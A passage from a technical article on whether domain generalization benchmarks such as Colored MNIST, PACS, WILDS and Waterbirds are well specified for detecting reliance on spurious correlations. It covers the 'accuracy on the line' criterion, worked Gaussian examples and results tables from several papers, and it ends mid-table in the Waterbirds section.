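For a = 0.5, the correlation has to fall below 47% of its training strength, and for a = 2, below 31%. The right-hand side is always less than one half, so in this model a spurious correlation that keeps half its strength in the test domain is still worth using.

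*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), gives a similar condition. The spurious correlation must be reversed OOD or have a "sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio". Lowering t or adding noise reduces that ratio. If t stays at 1 but the standard deviation of the spurious feature grows to s, the accuracy of f_all is Φ(2/√(1 + s²)), which falls below Φ(1) once s exceeds √3, about 1.73. The signal-to-noise ratio at that threshold is 0.58, compared with 0.41 when t is lowered instead. The threshold is higher with added noise because the noise also obscures the domain-general feature in the sum, so no single ratio works as a cutoff for every shift.

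### When the features are not Gaussian

Features of real images are rarely Gaussian. Theorists often make the weaker assumption that they are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more likely than under some Gaussian of a fixed width. Any feature with a limited range is sub-Gaussian.

Take the same product of the label and the predictor's sum, and let m be its average in the test domain and σ the width. If m is negative, a standard bound gives

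acc_OOD(f_all) ≤ exp(−m²/(2σ²))

The split is guaranteed to be well specified if the right-hand side is smaller than the accuracy of f_dg. In the Gaussian example, m = 1 + t and σ² = 2, so the guarantee requires t < −1.83. This means the correlation must reverse and become nearly twice as strong as it was in training.

The gap between −1.83 and 0.41 comes from knowing so little about the features. If m is positive, the bound gives no guarantee, because the product could be small and positive on every example, and such a predictor never makes a mistake. A strong reversal is therefore sufficient under the weak assumption, but not necessary. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, the conditions in the 2025 paper are both necessary and sufficient, as t < 0.41 is in the Gaussian example. Reversing the correlation outright is still safer for someone building a benchmark without a good model of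 the features.

### The three splits of Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is simple enough that we can check the definition against it exactly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flips a random quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. It then assigns each image a color that agrees with the resulting label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain.

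The test wouldn't work without the flipped labels. If shape always gave the right label, the best predictor could ignore color. With the flips, a model can exceed 75% accuracy only by using color.

Arjovsky and colleagues held out only the 10% domain, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold out each domain in turn, which gives three splits. We find f_all for each split by pooling the two training domains, which are equally large. The errors of shape and color are independent, so when the two disagree, the best predictor follows whichever is more reliable in the pooled data.

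| Domain held out (color agreement) | Color agreement in training | f_all follows | f_all, ID (%) | f_all, OOD (%) | Shape alone, OOD (%) | Well specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | color | 85 | 10 | 75 | yes |
| 80% | 50% | shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | no |
| 90% | 45% | shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | no |

Only the split that holds out the 10% domain is well specified. In the other two, the training data includes the reversed domain, which almost completely cancels the correlation between color and label in the other training domain. Color is then nearly useless for predicting the label, so training does not push f_all to use it. This is why ERM came close to 75% on both splits in DomainBed.

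The tie in the bottom row depends on measuring accuracy. A color that agrees with the label 45% of the time carries a little information, too little to change any answer but enough to shift the predicted probabilities. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes, and lower is better. By this measure, the best training predictor scores 0.559 ID and shape alone scores 0.562. On the 90% domain, the same predictor scores 0.626 and shape alone still scores 0.562. Using color helps slightly in training but hurts in the test, so the split counts as well specified by log loss. Stanford HAI reports that the team may look at measures other than accuracy in future work.

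### Why 75% is not the ceiling

*Fishr* (2021), which introduces another domain generalization algorithm, describes 75% as the accuracy from ideally ignoring color. But someone who knew that the correlation between color and label reverses in the third domain could get 90% by reversing predictions based on color. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* points out, a predictor restricted to domain-general features is unlikely to be the best in any particular domain.

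The same paper shows that a model can sometimes learn about the reversal without labels from the test domain. The model first predicts the labels of the new images from the domain-general feature, then uses these predictions to estimate how the spurious feature relates to the label there. On the 10% domain, predictions from shape are correct 75% of the time. Color agrees with these predictions on 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of the images. Since a quarter of the predictions are wrong, color must agree with the true labels on (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 10% of the images, and the model can now use color in reverse. This calculation relies on complementarity because it assumes that the errors made from shape are unrelated to color.

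The definition of a well-specified split is meant for predictors that stay the same from training to test, which covers ERM, IRM, Group DRO and CORAL as DomainBed and WILDS run them. A method that adapts to the test domain can use the spurious correlation and still do well on such a split, so a high score isn't evidence that it ignores spurious features.

### The choice of domains

A feature is spurious or domain-general only relative to a set of domains. Color, for example, is not inherently spurious. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes experiments on a flipped version of Colored MNIST, in which color keeps its relation to the label and shape does not. Similarly, if every hospital that will ever use a model inserts tubes before taking X-rays, the tube is a domain-general feature.

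Adding a training domain can also change whether a split is well specified. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. With the 10% domain held out and a 70% domain added, color agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training data, so f_all still relies on color and still fails. With a reversed 20% domain added instead, the agreement falls to 63%, below the 75% for shape, and the split is no longer well specified even though the test domain is the same. This would explain why accuracy on the worst domain recovered only when the new domain was reversed.

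A single test domain may also not represent the others. Suppose that t in the Gaussian example, which sets how well the tube predicts the diagnosis, is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across hospitals, and that the training hospitals have t = 1. The tube is a liability at hospitals with t below 0.41, which make up about a fifth of the remaining hospitals, so holding out one at random will usually give a misspecified split. The argument for domain-general features in *Invariant Risk Minimization* concerns the worst domain that could occur, while the definition of a well-specified split involves only one test domain.

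Whether a split is well specified also depends on which patients the test domain includes. Suppose it mixes patients for whom t = 1 with patients for whom t = −1. The accuracy of f_all is 92.1% on the first group and 50.0% on the second, while the domain-general feature scores 84.1% on both. f_all falls behind overall only if the second group makes up more than 19% of the test data. With a smaller share, the split is misspecified, even though it contains a group on which f_all performs at chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that something like this happens in real benchmarks.

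Differences in class frequencies between domains also complicate the definition of a stable feature. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* counts a feature as stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every domain. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung appears in 90% of collapsed lungs and 10% of healthy ones everywhere. At a hospital where half the X-rays show a collapsed lung, a patient with the shadow has a 90% chance of having the condition. At a hospital where only one X-ray in ten does, the chance is 50%. The shadow has the same relationship to the condition at both hospitals, but it isn't stable by this definition. For camera traps, where the mix of species differs from place to place, hardly any feature would be stable. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by sampling all classes equally often in every domain, as Ye and colleagues did for OoD-Bench,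 or by requiring only that the feature be equally common within each class across domains.

### Ideal predictors and trained networks

f_all is the best possible predictor for the training distribution, and no real network is that. On the well-specified split of Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network got 17.1% in the test, somewhat above the 10% of the ideal predictor, because it hadn't learned to rely on color alone. This difference is harmless. The opposite case, in which a network relies on a spurious feature that the ideal predictor doesn't need, is a more serious problem for the definition.

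*Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with an invented dialogue in which two students discuss an example. In every domain, a quantity y is an exact function of one set of inputs, x₁, with coefficients of around a million. A second set of inputs, x₂, is proportional to y by a factor that changes from domain to domain, and predicting y from x₂ requires only tiny coefficients. If there are fewer training examples than inputs, many rules fit the training data perfectly, and ordinary training tends to find one with small coefficients. The students conclude that the trained model would rely on x₂.

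Here x₁ alone predicts y without error, so x₂ is redundant and the example falls outside the definition's assumptions. With unlimited data, no predictor can outperform the best one that uses x₁ alone, so there is no gap for a test to detect. A trained network could still fail badly in a domain with a different factor.

Many photo datasets may be closer to this example than to Colored MNIST. People labeled the pictures in PACS by looking at them, and in nearly every picture a person can tell a giraffe from a guitar by its outline, so an ideal predictor would gain little from the background or texture. A network trained on a few thousand pictures may still use these features because they are easier to learn, as the dialogue's example of green texture and cows suggests. If the background then changes, the network's accuracy drops, so a test on those pictures measures something about its reliance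 on spurious features, regardless of how the ideal predictors perform.

One could repair the definition by taking f_all and f_dg to be the best predictors that a particular kind of network can learn from a limited amount of data. Shape would then be an imperfect cue even in PACS, and the background would no longer be redundant. But whether a split is well specified would then depend on the kind of network and the amount of data. A split could be well specified for a small network trained from scratch but misspecified for a large pretrained one that has already learned what giraffes look like.

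### A verdict for one purpose

A misspecified split can still be a useful dataset. Researchers who want to know whether a species classifier works at a new camera location should test it at one, and any spurious feature that happens to help there is an advantage. The sketches in PACS can show whether a network copes with an unfamiliar style. The definition only rules out concluding from a good score on such a split that the model doesn't depend on spurious features.

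A well-specified split also doesn't have to be realistic or useful for anything else. For example, a classifier for colored digits with a quarter of the labels wrong has no practical use.

Colored MNIST is easier to check because its makers know which feature is domain-general, which is spurious, and how often each agrees with the label. For tissue slides or satellite images, nobody has a complete list of the domain-general features, so we can't train f_dg and compute the right-hand side of the inequality. Any judgment about whether those datasets are well specified must therefore rely on indirect evidence.

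## Accuracy on the line as a sign of misspecification

Salaudeen and colleagues draw their indirect evidence from a plot of each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy. On a well-specified split, relying on a spurious feature raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so the two shouldn't always rise together. On many popular datasets they do, in a very regular pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets are misspecified.

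### The lines that Miller and colleagues found

Classical theory only bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of distance between the two distributions. Within that bound, two models with the same ID accuracy could differ widely OOD. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in practice in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and ran over 100,000 tests on the models and their training checkpoints.

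Miller and colleagues apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies before fitting a line. The transform maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. A step from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as large as a step from 50% to 51%, which makes sense because the former halves the errors. The points follow a straight line much more closely after the transform.

The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. In YCB-Objects, the model estimates the position of computer-rendered objects.

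| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
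| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The line usually lies below the diagonal, since most models do worse OOD than ID. But models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, changing the size of a network, its regularization or the length of training moved it along the line and rarely off it. So did training on random subsets with as little as 1% of the data.

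Of the datasets in the table, only FMoW and iWildCam belong to WILDS, and none belong to DomainBed. The very high values come mostly from test sets that closely resemble the training data, where nobody would expect a spurious correlation to reverse.

On Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals, ID and OOD accuracy had no clear linear relationship. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% OOD accuracy. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Miller and colleagues suspect this is partly because patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so the test set has fewer independent examples than patches. When they simulated this with CIFAR-10, making the test images more alike increased the spread much more than making the training images more alike.

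They conclude that for many shifts, improving ID accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy, though they leave open whether this is the best way to improve it. This is encouraging for anyone who trains models with ERM, but Salaudeen is less optimistic. He told Stanford HAI that researchers in the field tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

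### Why a line for every predictor implies misspecification

Miller and colleagues' lines describe the models they trained. The theoretical argument needs a stronger property, which covers every possible predictor f:

|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f)) − a·Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f))| ≤ ε

Here a is the slope of the line, and the tolerance ε is the furthest any predictor may lie above or below the line. When ε = 0, every predictor lies exactly on it.

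Salaudeen and colleagues argued in their 2024 workshop paper that benchmarks with a reversed spurious correlation don't have a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. The 2025 paper turns this into a theorem, proving that shifts that are both well specified and exactly on the line have measure zero. A shift picked at random from a continuous range will therefore have both properties with probability zero, although isolated exceptions may exist.

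The Gaussian example with two features shows why. In training, the domain-general feature and the spurious feature both have mean y. Let their means in the test domain be m·y and t·y, with the same noise as before. The example originally kept m at 1, but a smaller m can stand for blurry X-rays on which the lung itself is harder to see. A predictor that gives the features weights u and v, scaled so that u² + v² = 1, has these transformed accuracies:

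ID: u + v

OOD: m·u + t·v

If every predictor lies on a line with slope a, then m·u + t·v = a(u + v) for all weights. A predictor with all its weight on the domain-general feature gives m = a, and one with all its weight on the spurious feature gives t = a. An exact line therefore requires both class means to shrink by the same factor.

The tube and the lung then become harder to read to the same degree. The predictor that weights them equally has a transformed OOD accuracy of √2·a, compared with a for the domain-general feature alone. As long as the slope is positive, using the tube still helps, so the split is misspecified. If the lung's appearance keeps exactly its old relation to the diagnosis, m is 1, so t must also be 1 and nothing has changed.

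An experiment by Miller and colleagues is consistent with this. They added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images and so weakened all features in proportion.

The measure-zero result is weaker on its own than it seems. In the Gaussian example, a shift is a point (m, t) in the plane, and the shifts that give an exact line are those with m = t. These points have no area, so an exact line has probability zero even on a misspecified split. Real data never produce an exact line, so the result is useful only if something similar holds for approximate lines.

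In the example, accuracy on the line is a sign of misspecification. With m = 1 again, the predictor that uses only the domain-general feature and the one that uses only the spurious feature both get 84.1% right ID, so any line assigns them the same OOD accuracy. But if the split is well specified, t is below 0.41, and their actual OOD accuracies are 84.1% and at most 66.1%, respectively. Any line is therefore off by at least 0.29 on the probit scale for one of them. If every predictor were closer to the line than that, the split could not be well specified.

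Miller and colleagues offer their own theory of the lines, which also relies on proportional shrinking. In their model, the class means of d features form a vector μ. In the test domain it becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction chosen at random, and the noise grows from σ to γσ. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, a linear classifier trained without knowledge of Δ satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)| ≤ (β/(γσ))·√(2 log(2/δ)/d)

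The factor α weakens all features equally. The random part βΔ can hurt a classifier only if it points against the classifier's weights, and with very many features, a random direction almost never does so strongly. In their simulation with 100,000 features, both linear and nearest-neighbor classifiers fell on the predicted line.

This theory does not cover the shifts that matter here. When the link between the tube and the diagnosis weakens, the class means move in a direction the models use rather than a random one. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knew the models could choose Δ to break the linear trend. Surgeons at hospital C who insert tubes after taking the X-ray unintentionally have the same effect.

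### From a sample of models to every predictor

In a scatter plot, the tested models lie close to a line with positive slope. If all other predictors also lie close to that line, a well-specified split is practically ruled out, so the split is judged misspecified. The measurement is straightforward, and the mathematics holds up well in the Gaussian case. However, an audit cannot confirm the assumption about all other predictors, because it can only test a sample of models, which may not include the best domain-general predictor.

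An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Let t = 0 and m = 1, so that the tube is uninformative at hospital C and the split is well specified. Suppose every model in the sample comes from ERM and adds the two features with equal weights, as the best training predictor does. The models differ only in the variance s of the random noise each adds to the sum. The transformed accuracies are then 2/√(2 + s) ID and 1/√(2 + s) OOD.

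| Predictor | Added noise (variance) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0 | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| Both features | 2 | 84.1 | 69.1 |
| Both features | 6 | 76.0 | 63.8 |
| Both features | 14 | 69.1 | 59.9 |
| Domain-general feature only | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The first four models lie on a line with slope ½ and an R² of 1. An auditor who tested only these models would wrongly declare the split misspecified. The predictor in the last row has an OOD accuracy of 84.1%, whereas the line predicts 69.1% from its ID accuracy. Researchers call a model's distance above the line its effective robustness.

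The added noise represents anything that makes models worse without changing how much they rely on one cue relative to the other. A smaller training set or a shorter training run might do this, and Miller and colleagues varied both, among other things. Even a reversed correlation can go unnoticed in such a sample. At t = −0.5, the same four models still lie exactly on a rising line, though with a slope of ¼.

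The problem is visible only if the sample includes models that weight the cues differently. Halving the weight of the spurious feature lowers ID accuracy from 92.1% to 91.0% and raises OOD accuracy from 76.0% to 81.4%. Among such models, higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. But their ID accuracies differ by only about one percentage point, which is easy to miss in a plot where ID accuracy ranges from 69% to 92%.

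Real samples are less uniform than this one, so the example proves only that a line in a sample isn't enough to establish misspecification. A line is stronger evidence if some of the models rely less on spurious features. Adding models trained with IRM or Group DRO would help if those algorithms reduce that reliance as intended, but otherwise the sample would still be too uniform. Researchers wanted the benchmark in order to find out whether the algorithms work, so they can't assume that they do.

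On FMoW, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the satellite images fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, so the line there stayed the same under at least one change in how models learn. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks formed a separate line.

Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models fell off the line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Even the line for CIFAR-10.2, which has the highest R² in the table (0.997 over 1,060 models), doesn't hold for every predictor. A good fit is therefore not enough to assume the strong property, though this doesn't make CIFAR-10.2 a well-specified test.

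The choice of test examples matters as well as the choice of models. Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling different kinds of OOD examples can produce a line.

### Inverse patterns among more varied models

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, found a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on only some datasets. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks and tested them ID and OOD, varying the dataset, architecture and data augmentation. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe four typical patterns in plots of OOD against ID performance and suggest a reason for each.

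| Pattern | Example (training domain → test domain) | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet, clipart → sketch | mild shift |
| Vertical line: similar ID, different OOD accuracy | PACS, sketch → photo | several cues work ID, but not all of them work OOD |
| Flat line at low OOD accuracy | DomainNet, infographic → quick drawing | shift too severe for any model |
| No clear trend | Terra Incognita, camera location 46 → location 38 | as for the vertical line, but with a harder task |

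All four examples come from datasets in DomainBed. Each pairs one training domain with one test domain, whereas DomainBed trains on all domains but one, so the patterns may not hold on DomainBed's own splits. DomainNet appears twice with different patterns, so "accuracy on the line" is evidently a property of the split rather than the dataset.

Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling line anywhere and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues thought the choice of models might be responsible, so they looked for a trade-off in Camelyon17. They started from ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten further seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ERM models.

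For more variety they also trained groups of 24 last layers together, with an extra penalty:

L = L_classification + λ·L_diversity

The penalty L_diversity measures how similarly two models' outputs respond to changes in the input features, summed over all pairs of models in the group. Minimizing it pushes the models to rely on different features. Training with λ = 10 produced another 24,000 models.

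Teney and colleagues plotted each of the ten original networks separately. For nearly all of them, the ERM models' OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose over the course of training, though the ID differences were so small that the pattern was visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern was obvious among the more diverse models, which also showed a rising pattern next to it. OOD accuracy therefore seems to peak at some point, then fall as ID accuracy rises further.

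They then showed how easily a study can miss this. They kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks into one plot. The falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The original networks differ so much OOD (one network's plot covers 45% to 70%, another's 65% to 90%) that the differences between them hide the trend within each.

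Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, this time using ordinary training methods without the diversity penalty. One of the four is Waterbirds, a partly artificial dataset of bird photos. An inverse pattern is expected there because the link between bird and background reverses in the test. Another is WildTime-arXiv, where a model sorts the abstracts of research papers into 172 categories and the test papers come from a different period. Some fields grow and others shrink, so changed class frequencies could also produce the inverse pattern there, without any spurious feature.

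The first version of the paper contains some theory for why this happens. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) consider a linear regression that already uses some features and prove that adding one more spurious feature always lowers its ID loss. The effect on its OOD loss depends partly on how much the variances and correlations of the features differ between the two distributions.

Teney and colleagues call a falling line "misspecification" because the training objective conflicts with the goal of doing well OOD. Salaudeen and colleagues want a benchmark to have this conflict, and they describe a split with this conflict as well specified, which makes the two papers' terms easy to confuse.

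These results confirm that the choice of models can hide an inverse pattern, but they are weak evidence against inferring misspecification from a line, because Camelyon17 never had a clean one. Miller and colleagues had already singled it out as an exception, and nobody using the line as a criterion would have counted it as a clear case of misspecification. Teney and colleagues would have a stronger case if more varied models had deviated from a tight line, such as the one for FMoW. They argue, plausibly, that studies have looked at too few kinds of models, but they admit that it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

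Mania and Sra (2020) offer an explanation of the lines that supports Teney and colleagues' worry about sampling. It requires that weaker models are rarely right where stronger ones are wrong, which depends on how similar the trained models are as well as on the shift. Teney and colleagues note that even quite different architectures often learn similar things, so testing many architectures may add less variety than it seems.

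Tuning can narrow a sample further. Lynch and colleagues found neither a positive nor a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy in *Spawrious*, even though they had built reversed correlations into it. Teney and colleagues object that Lynch and colleagues tuned every method for ID accuracy. All the methods reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy, a range too narrow to show a trend.

### Other reasons for a broken line

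A split without a line is not necessarily well specified, even though well-specified splits rarely have one, because other things can also break a line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can break the line when a network memorizes them.

Their most informative experiment uses FMoW-CS, a version of the satellite dataset in which researchers made the region of the world go with the label in training. Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels with probability 0.5, trained more than 400 networks of different kinds and widths, and tested them on the original WILDS test set. Three results matter:

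- Networks that fitted the corrupted training labels perfectly had lower OOD accuracy the higher their ID accuracy was.
- Networks that fitted clean labels perfectly showed the usual rising trend.
- Networks trained on corrupted labels without fitting them perfectly, for example because training stopped early, also showed a rising trend, though a weaker one.

Training on the corrupted labels produced a falling trend in one group of networks and a rising trend in another, even though the training and test distributions were the same. Whether a split is well specified depends only on those distributions, so the answer must be the same for both groups. We therefore cannot tell from the direction of the trend whether a split is well specified.

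FMoW-CS also shows that accuracies can fall along a rising line even when a dataset contains a spurious correlation. Researchers deliberately added one to FMoW-CS, and with clean labels the models still followed such a line. This could mean that the correlation doesn't weaken enough in the test data to make the split well specified, or that the models all relied on it to a similar degree, but we can't tell which from the plot.

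Sanyal and colleagues got a similar result on Colored MNIST, where the trend turned from rising to falling as they added label noise. This experiment is harder to interpret because the noise may have made the split well specified as well as giving the network something to memorize. If color follows the noisy label, as in the original dataset, it helps an ideal predictor only when there is noise. Sanyal and colleagues also report that, on both datasets, the trend falls only when there is a spurious correlation, so a falling trend on those datasets does at least indicate that one is present.

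Their simulation removes this complication. It has 300 features, of which one determines the true label and the rest are irrelevant to it. An ideal predictor would use only the relevant feature, so there is nothing for a test of spurious correlations to detect, and the split isn't well specified. But the relevant feature can't account for flipped labels, so a classifier that fits them has to put weight on the irrelevant ones. If these features then shift in the test domain, the classifier makes mistakes. For a point that it puts in the positive class, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistake after the shift is at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

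Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier assigns any point to the positive class. The result applies when C is no larger than τγk. More training data with flipped labels made the classifier use more irrelevant features, which raises k. In the simulation, more data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, and with enough label noise the two became almost inversely related.

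This happens only if the shift pushes against the classifier's weights. The inverse relation appeared when the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst possible direction, and it gradually became a normal rising line as the angle approached 90 degrees. A random direction in 300 dimensions is usually close to 90 degrees from the worst one, so this kind of false alarm is possible but unlikely. Repetitive test images, which Miller and colleagues suspected in Camelyon17, seem a more common reason for accuracy on the line to fail without a spurious correlation.

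### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

If strong spurious correlations break the relation between ID and OOD accuracy, methods that depend on this relation should fail when such correlations are present. *ODP-Bench* provides some evidence by testing ten methods for predicting how well a model will do on unlabeled OOD images. One of them, Agreement, relies on the finding from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that when ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line, the ID and OOD rates at which pairs of models give the same answer do too. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line can stand in for the accuracy line.

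In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the methods to 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' real accuracies, where 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Average of ten methods | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.71 | 0.93 |
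| Office-Home | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| PACS | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| FMoW | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.19 | −0.64 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Waterbirds | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | −0.25 | −0.53 |

The last three datasets have the lowest averages of the 29. In each, an attribute is strongly correlated with the label in training, and the OOD test set is the group that goes against the correlation, such as blond men in CelebA. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and its spurious attributes are race and sex. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because the models are confidently wrong. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will often assign a high probability to the label "not blond" for a blond man.

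Each of these test groups contains only one class, which might also make accuracy harder to predict. A model can do well on blond men by answering "blond" more often. To check this, Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each class of PACS, where the classes have no strong spurious correlation. Five of the methods averaged between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the class, so having only one class in the test doesn't explain the failures.

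This is only indirect evidence that strong spurious correlations disturb the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy, because Yu and colleagues tested predictions made without labels, not how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. They had 30 models for each of the three datasets, and the CelebA test group contains just 180 images. The failures are also not specific to spurious correlations. The methods did almost as badly on Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita, whose test images were not chosen to go against a correlation.

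## What the dataset-by-dataset audit found

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets one at a time, checking each for accuracy on the line. They took a weak or negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy as a sign that a split may be well specified. According to Stanford HAI, they started with image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, then added CivilComments to see whether text has the same problem. They also went outside the two suites to test datasets in which a spurious correlation is supposed to change.

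Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line, including some whose creators had deliberately reversed a correlation. This result casts doubt on the criterion as well as on the datasets.

### Measuring a line

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a later paper with the same first author, repeats the measurement on several of the same datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, using more than 35 image architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and, for the comments, language models from BERT to GPT-2. Some networks started from pretrained weights and others were trained from scratch.

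They measured each model's ID accuracy on held-out data from the training domains and its OOD accuracy on a domain that no model had trained on. They then applied the probit transform to both accuracies and computed the Pearson correlation R between them. They count R above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, R below −0.3 as accuracy on the inverse line, and anything in between as weak.

A threshold of R = 0.3 is low because ID accuracy then accounts for only 9% of the variation in OOD accuracy. A dataset can therefore count as "on the line" even if the two accuracies are very weakly correlated, but the correlations for the complete test sets are much higher.

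To decide how many models they needed, Salaudeen and colleagues checked when one more model would change the correlation by less than 1%. This took 610 models for Camelyon17 and 1,010 for VLCS. The check guards against using too few models, but it can't show whether other kinds of model would fall on the same line.

### The results by split

The third column of the table gives the direction of the relation in the audit. The last column gives R from the follow-up, with the test domain in brackets.

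| Dataset or setting | Accuracy measure | Relation in the audit | R in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | average | strong, positive | 0.81 (sketches) |
| Terra Incognita | average | strong, positive | 0.89 (camera location 46) |
| FMoW | average | strong, positive | |
| CivilComments | average | strong, positive | 0.98 (one demographic split) |
| CivilComments, some splits | by split | weak or negative | |
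| Waterbirds | average | strong, positive | |
| Waterbirds | worst group | weak or negative | |
| Spawrious, most settings | average | strong, positive | |
| Spawrious, one setting | average | weak or negative | |
| Covid-CXR, some splits | average | weak or negative | |
| Colored MNIST | average | weak or negative | |

FMoW is the best-supported positive result, because Miller and colleagues had already found a very tight linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on it, using a different set of models. Colored MNIST, whose color cue reverses in one domain, gives the expected result, although calculation shows that only the split that tests on the reversed domain is well specified.

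The PACS fit is much looser than those of Miller and colleagues. R = 0.81 means ID accuracy accounts for 66% of the variation in OOD accuracy, compared with 99% for many of the CIFAR-10 test sets. Suppose the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, the distance from 69% to 84%. The typical model then misses the line by 0.5 × √(1 − 0.81²), or 0.29. In the earlier Gaussian example, a well-specified split required at least one predictor to be 0.29 away from any line, so the PACS fit can't rule out a well-specified split. The case against PACS depends more on how its creators collected the images, since nothing in that process would reverse a correlation.

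The Pearson correlation of 0.98 for CivilComments also needs some caution. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, is 0.90 on the same data. A few very poor models can push the Pearson correlation close to 1 by widening the range of the data, even if the better models follow the line less closely. For Terra Incognita and PACS, Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions.

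### Waterbirds and the accuracy of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues, who also proposed Group DRO, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, but in the test data each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

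Waterbirds isn't one of the ten WILDS datasets, and Lynch and colleagues list Waterbirds and WILDS as separate benchmarks. The WILDS software can load Waterbirds as an additional dataset, which is probably why people sometimes count it as part of the suite. Because it isn't, a result on Waterbirds isn't evidence about the quality of WILDS.

Because we know how the backgrounds change, we can estimate whether the split is well specified. Suppose both kinds of bird are equally common, and the bird's appearance is a Gaussian cue that on its own gives the right answer 95% of the time. The background agrees with the label 95% of the time in training, so it shifts the log odds up or down by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The best predictor for the training data combines the two cues.

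| Test photos | Bird and background (%) | Bird alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Usual background | 99.4 | 95.0 |
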